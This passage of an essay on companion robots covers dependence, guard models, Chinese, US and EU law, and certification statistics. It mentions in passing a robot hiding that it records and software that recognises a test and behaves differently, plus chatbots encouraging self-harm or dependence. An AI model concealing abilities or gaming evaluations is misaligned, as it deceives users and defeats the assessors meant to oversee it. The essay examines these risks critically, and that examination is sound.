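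The philosopher John Danaher defends the robot's show of affection. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he separates three things that people call deception:

- A robot may say something false about the world, for example that the widow's sister is too busy to talk.
- It may appear to have a feeling or ability that it lacks, such as fondness.
- It may hide an ability that it has, such as recording while its cameras seem to be off.

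Danaher argues that a robot's appearance of fondness isn't really deception. We judge other people's feelings by their behaviour because we have no other access to them, so he thinks we should judge a robot the same way. He considers it much worse for a robot to hide its abilities, and calls this a betrayal.

His defence is strongest for a robot whose behaviour stays consistent. But we judge a friend's affection by what they do over many years, including when it is inconvenient, as well as by their friendly remarks. The robot can be warm every evening without giving anything up, and its maker can alter or end that warmth with an update. So the robot's behaviour is still rather weak evidence that it is the widow's friend.

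A check could make the robot say regularly that it has no feelings, but the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog told Calo that people remain open to manipulation even when they know that their companion is a robot. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the most widespread sign of reliance was treating the AI as a real companion with experiences of its own. One user asked about its life as a spy. This was probably a game, since adults who use such apps have presumably been told that they are talking to software. But a person with dementia who can't remember that her husband has died may also not remember what the robot is.

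In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family carers met a talking Pepper humanoid. Nearly all thought that such robots could help with loneliness, but many worried about patronising or childish language. Such language could be another cumulative harm, because a woman may laugh at "Well done, you finished your soup!" once but feel humiliated after hearing it every day for a month.

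### When the service ends

The widow may also lose a robot she has come to rely on. Sony launched its robot dog AIBO in 1999, stopped making it in 2006 and ended its repair service in 2014. Owners looked for spare parts in other AIBOs, which they called organ donors, and some held funerals for their robots in Buddhist temples.

An AIBO could keep working until a part broke, but Moxie, a talking robot for children aged about five to ten, depended on its maker's servers. In December 2024, that maker, the American company Embodied, announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through and that Moxie would soon stop working. Parents who had paid about $800 had to explain this to their children, and Embodied offered them a letter to help. The company later released software that let owners run Moxie from a home computer, though this required some technical skill.

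Companion software has caused similar distress. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of the app Soulmate, after which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Even a brief interruption can distress someone who relies on such an app to stay calm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which examines teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack on waking up to find the site unavailable. It also describes a model update that changed the personality by which a user recognised their companion. An update could likewise change the personality of the robot in the widow's flat while leaving its appearance the same.

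People also lose pets and friends, and few would advise a lonely person never to get a dog. But a company can often prevent the loss of a robot or give plenty of warning. An ethics check can stop the robot from promising that it will always be there, but it can't keep the servers running or pay for repairs. A robot that runs entirely on its own hardware could keep working if its maker went bankrupt. Respess and colleagues recommend local, offline language models for privacy, and these would also make the robot less dependent on its maker.

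### What Paro and ElliQ have done for people

None of this means that people would be better off without companion robots. The Australian government's medical research council funded the largest trial of Paro, the robot seal, which involved 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that one group had 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. A second group received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and a third received their usual care.

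In video recordings, residents with the working Paro seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care. They also looked at and talked to the seal more than residents with the inactive one did. But the working seal had no clear advantage over the inactive one for mood or agitation, and agitation scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ between the groups. A soft toy may therefore provide much of the benefit, and residents would be unlikely to lose that benefit because of a software update.

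*The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013) reports a smaller trial in New Zealand that measured loneliness directly. The trial followed 40 care-home residents for twelve weeks, almost as long as the widow's ninety evenings. Residents who took part in sessions with Paro became less lonely than those in the comparison group. In both trials, residents used Paro in short sessions with staff and other people nearby. The results are good evidence for that kind of use, but they don't show what happens when someone lives alone with a robot that talks.

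ElliQ's users are in a situation closer to the widow's, but the evidence about them is weaker. New York State's Office for the Aging paid for ElliQ robots for more than 800 older people and in 2023 announced a "95% reduction in loneliness". This probably means that 95% of the users who answered felt less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95%. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the robot, from the attention of joining the programme, or from unhappy users dropping out. Many users still seem to have liked having ElliQ, which matters to someone who would otherwise spend the evening in silence.

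A ban on companion robots would also remove these benefits. The practical question is whether a robot can keep someone company and also detect when it has begun to replace other people in that person's life.

### Checks that look further back

Some developers have built checks that examine more than the latest sentence. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a guard that reviews a conversation after every three exchanges. The guard looks for signs of distress and distorted thinking, then advises the chatbot on how to continue. The researchers tested the guard with language models that played patients and filled in a depression questionnaire before and after talking to two Character.AI characters.

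Without the guard, depression scores rose by a clinically important amount in 9.4% of conversations with one character and 4.2% with the other, and both figures fell to zero with it. This is promising, but 4.2% was probably one conversation in 24. The rate for the first character was 29.2% in an earlier round without the guard, so the results vary a lot between runs. Each conversation also lasted only ten exchanges, while the questionnaire asks about the past two weeks. Simulated patients can still answer it, but their answers aren't evidence of how a person would feel after months with a robot.

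A check that reads the whole conversation can still miss accumulated harm if it was trained to detect single unacceptable replies. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a guard that receives the dialogue so far along with the newest reply. To train it, its developers found the first unacceptable reply in each bad conversation, then used the text through that reply as an unsafe example and the text before it as a safe one. The widow's ninety evenings contain no such reply, so a guard trained this way could process all of them and flag nothing, which would be correct by its training standard.

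Another approach is to look for replies that lead to isolation. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, instructed a language model to flag replies that encourage excessive attachment or withdrawal from other people, among other problems. The model caught 59% of the unsuitable replies and let 95% of the suitable ones through. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose guard model, caught none of the unsuitable replies, which suggests that makers can't rely on a standard filter for this. But the test used single exchanges, so it didn't measure whether the system could detect a slow change.

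Nguyen and colleagues examined what users say, which is probably a better place to look for the widow's problem. They tested whether language models could recognise 14 signs of reliance, and at least one version worked satisfactorily for 12 of them. None did for the two signs closest to her case, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the AI. The researchers had only five examples of the first and one of the second, too few to test either properly. Of the chat histories with usable dates, about half covered no more than a few hours. The models could also read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which is possible in a nightly review but not before the robot replies.

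A time limit is much simpler. The U1's two-hour reminder would never interrupt the widow, because each of her chats lasts forty minutes, but over the ninety evenings they add up to 60 hours. A weekly limit could catch this. Social media research offers some evidence for limits. Hunt, Marx and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, asked some of 143 students to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three platforms, and after three weeks these students were less lonely than the others. But students have other people nearby. If the robot stops talking at eight o'clock, the widow may ring her sister or sit alone until bedtime.

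The robot could instead change how it talks. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) recommends that AI companions be able to express concern, hesitation and measured disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the response to the pattern, such as by asking for the user's own view before giving advice, or mentioning other people who might help. After a week without a call, the robot could say, "You haven't mentioned your sister lately. How is she?" The question is unlikely to do much harm if the user has a good reason for not calling, and it may help if she has been waiting for someone to ask.

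### Reports to carers and their cost in privacy

If gentle questions don't work, the robot could tell someone. A monthly note to the widow's daughter might report that her mother talks to the robot every evening and no longer mentions anyone else. The daughter can find out whether her mother is ill, has quarrelled with her sister or is content, and she can visit. No published trial appears to have measured whether such reports reduce loneliness. They would probably be most useful for people whose withdrawal nobody else would notice, unlike the widow, whose sister already knows that the calls have stopped.

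A check that follows the history has to monitor the relationship it protects. Over ninety evenings, the widow may talk about her marriage, her money and what she really thinks of her daughter. Some of this concerns people who never agreed to let a robot listen. If she knows the robot may report to her family, she may stop confiding in it and lose one of the main benefits of having it. A relative who wants to control her could also misuse the reports.

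Nguyen and colleagues warn that companies could also use signs of reliance to personalise the product or increase its use. A score that helps a safety team find users who are becoming too attached would also help a sales team find those least likely to cancel. A robot that calculated such a score without telling the user would come close to having the kind of hidden ability that Danaher calls a betrayal.

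Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much an AI remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, because shared memories strengthen attachment. But a check on cumulative harm needs a long memory. A maker could meet both demands by keeping two records. The part of the robot that talks would forget most of each conversation, while the check would keep only a few weekly numbers, stored in the robot and visible to the widow. This would protect her privacy well, but the check would still miss a change such as her giving up the choir.

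The check should require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, as Nguyen and colleagues argue. They also argue that an automated warning alone should never trigger a drastic response. Three quiet weeks are enough reason for the robot to ask the widow about her sister. Messaging her daughter should require stronger evidence and, ideally, the widow's agreement, given before anyone had a reason to send a message.

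## What the law requires companion robots to check

Since 15 July 2026, China has required companies offering human-like AI companionship to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if they find clear signs that the user may kill themselves. California and New York instead require a referral to crisis services. The European Union bans some kinds of manipulation but doesn't prescribe a check to prevent them. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with chatbots in mind, so whether they cover a physical robot depends on each law's definitions.

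### China's measures and the robots they cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. According to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a natural person's personality, thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

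Neither the final measures nor the December 2025 draft mentions robots. The draft covered "products or services", while the final version covers only services. A talking humanoid is very likely covered, because the measures include speech and video and leave the list of formats open. The robot seal Paro almost certainly isn't, because a seal that never speaks doesn't imitate a natural person. Animal-shaped robots that converse are harder to classify. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* suggested that a virtual pet's status under the draft would depend on whether it offered continuing emotional interaction. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, consider that term too vague and want the measures to name AI pets.

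The departments changed several of the main protections between the draft and the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The provider assesses users' dependence and intervenes if they show signs of addiction. | The provider must not pander to users or induce dependence, damaging their real relationships. Users who seem dependent get a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. |
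| Crisis | A human operator takes over if a user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact. | The provider must offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but no human has to take over. |
| Minors | Emotional companionship requires a guardian's consent. | Nobody under 18 may have a virtual relative or partner. Other human-like services require a guardian's consent for children under 14. |
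| Older people | The service must not simulate a user's relatives. | The provider must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings and respond to requests for help. |
| Breaks | After two hours of continuous use, users get a reminder to pause. | After every two hours of continuous use, users get a reminder to watch the time. |
| Fines | The draft set none of its own. | Fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan. |

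Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links the two-hour reminder to users who seem dependent, but the relevant article of the rules applies it to all users. The U1's two-hour reminder closely matches this requirement.

The rule on goodbyes is one of the strictest. When a user asks to leave, by voice or otherwise, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the reply that kept people chatting longest was "One more thing before you go". A robot that said this even once would probably break the rule.

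### What counts as a clear sign

The crisis rule has two levels. If the provider finds that a user is in extreme distress, the service must try to calm her and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that she is about to harm herself, the provider must also intervene and contact someone. A user who says "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" might reach the first level but probably not the second.

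The measures don't require the robot to ask the widow what she means. The duty to contact someone begins only when the provider discovers the danger, so a robot that never asks will trigger it less often. A general duty to identify risks promptly limits this loophole, but the measures don't specify how many cases a check may miss.

The rule on relatives, deleted from the draft, would have barred a company from selling Joan a robot that posed as Peter, the dead husband she keeps asking for. The final measures contain no such ban for adults, and UBTech plans to make some robots with the face and voice of a particular person. Separate draft rules on digital humans would restrict the use of a dead person's likeness, according to 段 and colleagues, but those rules cover virtual figures, not robots.

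董 and 汪 also object that the measures identify vulnerable people only by age. A 45-year-old with severe depression gets no special protection, although he may be at greater risk than a healthy 70-year-old. They propose that providers assess users' mental state before unlocking the most immersive features, repeat the assessment when behaviour changes, and let users appeal to a person. This would protect more people, but it would require companies to collect very sensitive information, and a lonely person might give the answers that unlock those features.

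Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, expected the draft to impose significant new compliance burdens. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), less than a quarter of the price of one U1 Ultra, and applies when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities' power to suspend a service is a much greater threat to a company.

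### The committee that Chinese law does require

The interim measures also require providers to have an ethics review system, which is listed alongside algorithm audits, data security and emergency plans. An ethics committee carries out this review. UBTech was probably referring to this duty when it announced its "ethics review mechanism" a week after the measures took effect.

Under the separate ethics review measures, published on 2 April 2026, reviewers consider human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Outside experts must then review some projects a second time, including human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may count as such systems. A company can skip the second review if another approval procedure already makes ethics a condition. Small companies can turn to an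 outside ethics centre.

The committee might ask whether the robot should encourage a widow to confide in it at all, a question that checks on individual sentences would not address.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws specifically on AI companions. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) and *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026) show how these laws differ.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
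|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the companion is AI | Required if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and always for known minors | Required for everyone, at the start and at least every three hours |
| Self-harm | A procedure to avoid producing such content and to refer users to crisis services | A procedure to detect suicidal or self-harming statements and refer users to crisis services |
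| Known minors | A break reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content | No special rules |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher | The attorney general can seek court orders and penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

Both laws can apply to robots. California exempts voice-controlled devices only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, and companion robots are built to do both. New York's definition covers systems that remember the user, ask about feelings unprompted and keep up a personal dialogue. ElliQ appears to fit that definition, so its maker would need a procedure for handling suicidal statements, which its code of ethics does not mention.

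California's test for the notice works badly for people with dementia. A reasonable person wouldn't mistake a talking lamp for a human, so the robot doesn't have to give an adult the notice, even if that adult is confused. New York avoids this by requiring the notice for everyone. Under that rule, Joan would be told every three hours that she is talking to a machine, though she might forget before the next notice.

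The limits on sexual content also have gaps. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures against showing sexually explicit images to a user known to be a minor, or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Kumma, the AI teddy bear, has no screen, and a spoken description of sexual practices might not break either rule. SB 243 also doesn't mention matches or knives. China's measures are broader here because they ban content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour.

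AI toys also have to comply with the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13 but doesn't regulate what a toy says to them. In January 2026 Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots in California, which would not depend on a check working inside the toy.

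Padilla's original version of SB 243 was stricter too. It would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that there wasn't enough evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Business groups opposed a requirement for independent audits, arguing that they would be costly and might not make users safer. Legislators removed both provisions.

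### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers AI systems whether they run in an app or a robot. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation with the same effect. These bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

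The bans also cover systems that have this effect unintentionally. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, includes harm that builds up over time. The Act therefore comes closer than the American laws to covering the widow's ninety evenings. A national authority would still have to show that the robot had exploited her age or manipulated her, and that losing touch with her sister was significant harm. If she were 50 and lonely, the authority would also have to argue that loneliness was a specific social situation.

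For ordinary conversation, the EU AI Act clearly requires only a notice that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A robot that infers emotions from faces or voices may count as high-risk, because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. Its provider would then need risk management, logs and human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys. Some members of the European Parliament want to classify all AI companions as high-risk.

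The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, so the ban doesn't cover a toy that infers a child's emotions from their face at home. Geopolitechs incorrectly claims that the Act bans emotion recognition in toys.

### Enforcement so far

Most enforcement has concerned apps and relied on older laws. In June 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company behind the chat app Zhumengdao after reports that it had encouraged a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. Italy's data-protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, asking how they assess and reduce harm to children. The same month, it accused Apitor, a maker of robot toys, of letting another company collect children's locations without parental consent. Although that case involved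 a physical robot, it concerned data collection, not the robot's behaviour.

China's new measures were already affecting products before the rules took effect. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents. Withdrawing a product may be the simplest way to comply, but it can also cause the kind of sudden loss that distressed Soulmate users. The measures require providers to give advance notice before closing a service, or to announce the closure promptly if advance notice is impossible, but they don't require providers to keep a robot working.

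Lawsuits have put more pressure on American companies than the new state laws have. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024, sued Character.AI over the design of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let product-liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026. 辛 and colleagues present the case as the first of its kind to end with a company bearing real responsibility, but because the parties settled, no court decided whether the design had caused Setzer's death.

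The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege in their case against OpenAI that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never intervened effectively. OpenAI replies that he deliberately bypassed its safeguards and had been suicidal for years. The case was still pre-trial when 辛 and colleagues published their report in July 2026. If the allegation is true, the systems detected the danger correctly, but the company failed to respond effectively to the warning.

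### Duties that an inspector can test

Most of these laws require particular functions and procedures rather than moral behavior. An inspector can leave a U1 running for two hours to see whether the reminder comes, or say goodbye fifty times and count how often the robot tries to keep her talking. Another inspector should get the same results. The maker also knows what to build, and the state doesn't have to decide how a robot should answer Joan.

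Legislators dropped the audits from SB 243, but the law still requires operators to publish their crisis procedures and, from July 2027, to report each year how many users they referred to crisis services. That count leaves out users whose distress the check missed, so a low number may mean that few users were in distress or that the guard model failed to detect many who were.

A robot can also pass every test and still do harm. The widow's robot could comply with the main duties in California and New York throughout the ninety evenings when she lost touch with her sister. The adults who became attached to Character.AI and Replika presumably knew they were talking to a machine, although 段 and colleagues expect this knowledge to make emotional dependence much less likely.

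Xin argues that the American laws treat users as rational individuals who can protect themselves once they have the facts, while China's approach takes account of their relationships with other people. China's ban on inducing dependence could apply to the widow's robot, but it doesn't specify how an engineer should distinguish inducing dependence from being good company. In Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute acknowledged that supporting standards still needed work.

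Broad norms also give officials more power over what a robot may say. The same article that bans encouraging suicide bans content that violates "core socialist values" or promotes "historical nihilism", a term for accounts of the past that the Chinese state rejects. A check built to comply with it would interrupt some political conversations as well as dangerous ones. For example, a robot could change the subject when an old man tries to talk about what happened to his family in the 1960s.

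China's safety assessments can help officials look for harms that nobody has listed. A provider must carry one out when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service, complaints, and how the provider handles crises. If older users' hours kept rising, officials could ask why, even if every reminder had worked. Officials review the reports on paper once a year and can inspect a provider that fails to carry out a required assessment.

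## What a certificate of ethical behaviour can attest

A daughter choosing a robot for her widowed mother probably won't read the maker's safety report, though an official might. She is more likely to look for a mark on the box. If the mark read "ethically certified", she could reasonably take it to mean that the robot will treat her mother well, even if an assessor had awarded it for something much narrower.

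### Four things that a mark might cover

A certificate for a companion robot could cover any of the following:

- The maker's procedures. An assessor reads documents and interviews staff to find out whether the company has an ethics committee, records known hazards and handles complaints.
- The physical safety of the hardware. An assessor measures how hot the battery gets, how hard the arm presses and whether the robot tips over.
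- The presence of stated functions. An assessor checks that the robot gives its two-hour reminder, for example, or lets the user end a conversation.
- The robot's conduct. An assessor judges whether the robot's words and actions towards people are acceptable in the situations it will meet.

The daughter wants to know about the robot's conduct, which is the hardest of these to assess. A robot can say something cruel even if its maker has excellent procedures and its battery is very safe.

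Certifying a function can still be worthwhile. Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist for Mint, describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing. It fell on its back and kept moving until staff pinned it down to switch it off. She wants home robots to have a hardware switch that cuts power to the motors without relying on Wi-Fi or the robot's software. An inspector could test such a switch in a minute, and the result wouldn't depend on anyone's moral views.

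### The main standards and schemes

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers the safety of robots that help or work near people outside factories. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition was still in force. The testing company Intertek refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so the new edition may have been published since.

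Most of the 124-page draft that ISO circulated in 2024 concerns physical hazards such as batteries, noise and collisions. It has about a page on mental stress and a short clause on autonomous decisions. That clause has the same headings as the one on static electricity: design the hazard out, add safeguards, inform the user and verify the result. These steps are harder to apply to speech, because a designer can't remove every hurtful sentence in advance if the robot composes its own.

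A certificate under this standard may be unrelated to conversation. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *어깨 근력 보조하는 현대차·기아 ‘엑스블 숄더’, 착용로봇 최초 KS인증 획득* reports that the certification company DNV awarded one in 2025 to the X-ble Shoulder, a wearable device from Hyundai and Kia. The device supports a worker's arms with springs and has no electric motor.

The British standard BS 8611 is much closer to the daughter's concern. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) says the standard helps designers, managers and operators identify ethical hazards, including psychological and social ones, throughout a robot's life. BS 8611 is a guide, so a maker can follow its advice but can't claim to comply with it.

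IEEE, an international association of engineers, has produced several relevant standards. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes IEEE 7001, then still in development, as setting measurable and testable levels of transparency. At one of the middle levels for users, a robot must be able to explain on request what it has just done. That would help a nurse investigate a bad reply, but a robot that meets this requirement can still give bad replies.

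IEEE 7014 covers systems that imitate empathy, including when a maker withdraws one from use (IEEE, 2024). A companion document, IEEE 7014.1, applies to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or "empathic partners" (IEEE, 2026). The Emotional AI Lab, whose head Andrew McStay chaired the working group, says the work also covers robots.

IEEE 7014.1 addresses several problems that a check on single sentences misses. According to the Emotional AI Lab's summary, makers should design for wellbeing instead of longer use, protect children and vulnerable users by design, avoid deceptive imitation of real people, and support their claims with evidence. UBTech's plan to copy particular people's faces and voices would need careful examination under the rule on imitation. McStay recommends the document to regulators in *Intimate functionality*, published by Tech Policy Press,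 though as its chair he is hardly neutral. IEEE 7014.1 is a recommended practice, so a maker who follows it doesn't automatically receive a certification mark.

IEEE offers a mark through a separate programme, CertifAIEd. An assessor profiles the product's ethical risks and selects criteria to match. The maker gathers evidence for each criterion. According to IEEE, the maker then submits a "Case for Ethics" describing how the product meets the criteria. If the certifier accepts the case, the maker may use the mark.

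IEEE is inconsistent about what its CertifAIEd mark shows. In one place it says the mark confirms that a system conforms to ethical criteria. In its account of software for which the City of Vienna obtained certification, it says the mark demonstrates the organisation's effort to deliver a more trustworthy system, but a company can make a real effort and still fail to deliver one. IEEE also licenses a basic assessment under the CertifAIEd name that does not meet the requirements for full certification, and a shopper could easily overlook the difference.

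China's 2026 standards system for humanoid robots is a plan for many separate standards, so a robot can't pass or fail it as a whole. Digital Watch's *Safety and ethics standards for robotics established in China* lists six parts, including safety and ethics throughout the robot's life. More than 120 research institutions, companies and users developed the system under the industry ministry. 段 and colleagues discuss it mainly as a response to physical risks, which require collision protection and an emergency stop.

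South Korea has a scheme specifically for companion robots. ZDNet Korea's *반려로봇 품질인증 받는다…국표원, KS 인증 대상 품목 지정* reported in April 2026 that the national standards agency had made them eligible for the KS quality mark. Assessors will test voice and face recognition, the response to emergencies, battery overheating, and resistance to heat and fire, and will inspect the factory and after-sales service. The proposed certifier, the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, had to pass an evaluation before it could begin certifying robots.

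| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses | Vulnerable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Mainly physical safety | A certification company, such as DNV | The 2024 draft has a clause on mental stress but no separate one on vulnerable users. |
| BS 8611 | Ethical hazards in design and use | The maker, as guidance | It includes psychological and social hazards. |
| IEEE 7001 | How well people can find out what a system does and why | The maker or an outside assessor | Its levels concern users in general. |
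| IEEE 7014 and 7014.1 | Design and use of imitated empathy | The maker, unless it hires someone | 7014.1 calls for protection of children and vulnerable users by design. |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Evidence that a product meets selected ethical criteria | An authorised assessor and certifier | The criteria depend on the product's risk profile. |
| China's 2026 system | A framework of technical, safety and ethical standards | No single certifier | None of its six parts is specifically about them. |
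| South Korea's KS mark | Functions, physical safety and factory quality | The Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, once approved | Assessors test the response to emergencies. |

None of these schemes appears to limit how often an ethics check may miss a problem or raise a false alarm. A CertifAIEd assessor could examine evidence about such a check, and the Korean test of emergency responses might trigger one, but neither would test the check in general. No companion robot on sale appears to hold a certificate of its conduct under any of these schemes, although some have probably passed tests of their batteries, motors or radio equipment.

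Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to standards and to social and ethical questions. Certifiers therefore have far more research to draw on when testing whether a robot avoids collisions than when testing whether it behaves kindly.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure would show

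Suppose an assessor decides to test conduct anyway. She gives the robot 3,000 situations, and it responds acceptably every time.

If the true chance of failure in each situation is p, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^3,000. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is about 5%, and for higher rates it is even lower. After 3,000 successes, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit after n tests without a failure at about 3 divided by n.

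This result is good for 3,000 tests, but it is weak assurance for a companion robot. If a robot gives 100 replies a day, a failure rate just under the limit would mean about one failure every ten days for each user, or 1,000 a day among 10,000 users. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that.

| Highest acceptable failure rate at 100 replies a day | Tests needed without a failure |
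|---|---|
| Once every ten days for each user | 3,000 |
| Once a year for each user | About 110,000 |
| Once every ten years for each user | About 1.1 million |
| Once a day among 10,000 users | About 3 million |

A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. If the maker fixed the fault and reran the same tests, a perfect score would be weaker evidence, because the maker would have adjusted the robot to those situations. The assessor would need to test the robot in 3,000 new situations.

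She also has to recognise failures. If she and her colleagues notice only half of them, 3,000 apparent successes show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 500. Missed failures are a serious problem in emotional conversations, where clinicians often disagree about what counts as a good reply.

Certificates for hardware can specify much lower failure probabilities. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* describes an ultrasonic sensor that detects people near a robot. Sonair, its maker, puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one failure in about 760 years of continuous operation. Showing this by testing alone would take about 20 million hours without a failure.

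Engineers usually estimate a system's failure rate by combining the known failure rates of its components with an analysis of what happens when each one breaks. An ethics check mostly fails by misjudging a situation, not because a part wears out, so an assessor has no comparable rates to combine. A formal proof can show that the check acts according to its labels, but not how often those labels are wrong.

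### Why a home is a poor fit for the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. In a home, one mistake often leads to more. If the robot wrongly records that the widow's sister has died, it may offer condolences on Monday, avoid mentioning the sister on Tuesday and discourage the widow from calling her on Wednesday.

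Suppose the assessor's 3,000 replies came from 30 conversations of 100 replies each. If a conversation tends to go well or badly as a whole, she has in effect carried out only 30 tests. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of about one bad conversation in ten. Testing the same robot with more people helps, but copies of the same software share the same faults, so an update could cause the same failure in thousands of homes at once.

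The calculation also assumes that the tests represent actual use. An assessor can collect common remarks, but homes differ in language, family history, background noise and illness. A sample that represents the average buyer may include very few people who, like Joan, have dementia. If 90 of the 3,000 tests involve people with dementia, a perfect score shows only that the failure rate for them is below about 1 in 30.

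Representative testing also leaves out most emergencies. If one remark in 10,000 hints at suicide, a random sample of 3,000 remarks has a 74% chance of including no such hints. The assessor should test thousands of them separately, as consumer groups did when they deliberately asked AI toys about matches and knives. The certificate would then need to give separate results for emergencies and ordinary use.

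Long relationships are even harder to sample. The widow in the earlier example stopped ringing her sister over the course of ninety evenings, and that whole history counts as one test, however many sentences it contains. Observing 3,000 households for ninety days would take 270,000 household-days. Simulated users would be much cheaper, but they can't replace real ones.

### Updates and the choice of tests

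Like a formal proof, a test result applies to only one version of the software. A maker can address this by putting the version number on the certificate and having each new version recertified. That works for a robot whose software changes once a year. If the robot uses a language model that runs on another company's servers, that company may change the model more often, and a small change can affect replies on unrelated subjects.

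Recertification can also delay urgent repairs. The X-ble Shoulder took three months to get its Korean quality mark, according to ZDNet Korea's *현대차·기아 '엑스블 숄더', 국내 첫 착용로봇 KS인증*. The certifier examined the factory and the product before a committee decided. If a robot is telling children where to find matches, it should be fixed sooner than that. A certifier could allow emergency fixes immediately and suspend the mark until the new version passes. The maker would also need to tell owners about the suspension, since a mark printed on the robot can't change.

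Makers also have an incentive to choose easy tests. In the CertifAIEd process, the assessor selects the criteria but the maker gathers the evidence. A maker who wants an impressive result might submit thousands of polite conversations with healthy adults and very few with confused adults.

Independent assessors can reduce this problem if they choose the situations, keep them secret until the test and buy the robot from an ordinary shop. Secrecy matters because a maker can program software to recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests on its diesel cars. Assessors also need protection from commercial pressure, since a maker who pays for certification can take its business elsewhere. Funding assessors with public money or a levy on all makers would make them less dependent on any one maker.

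Having an independent assessor doesn't settle moral disagreements like the one over Joan's question about Peter, so the certificate should name the norms the assessor applied. A family can then reject a robot that passed by standards they don't share.

### Misplaced trust

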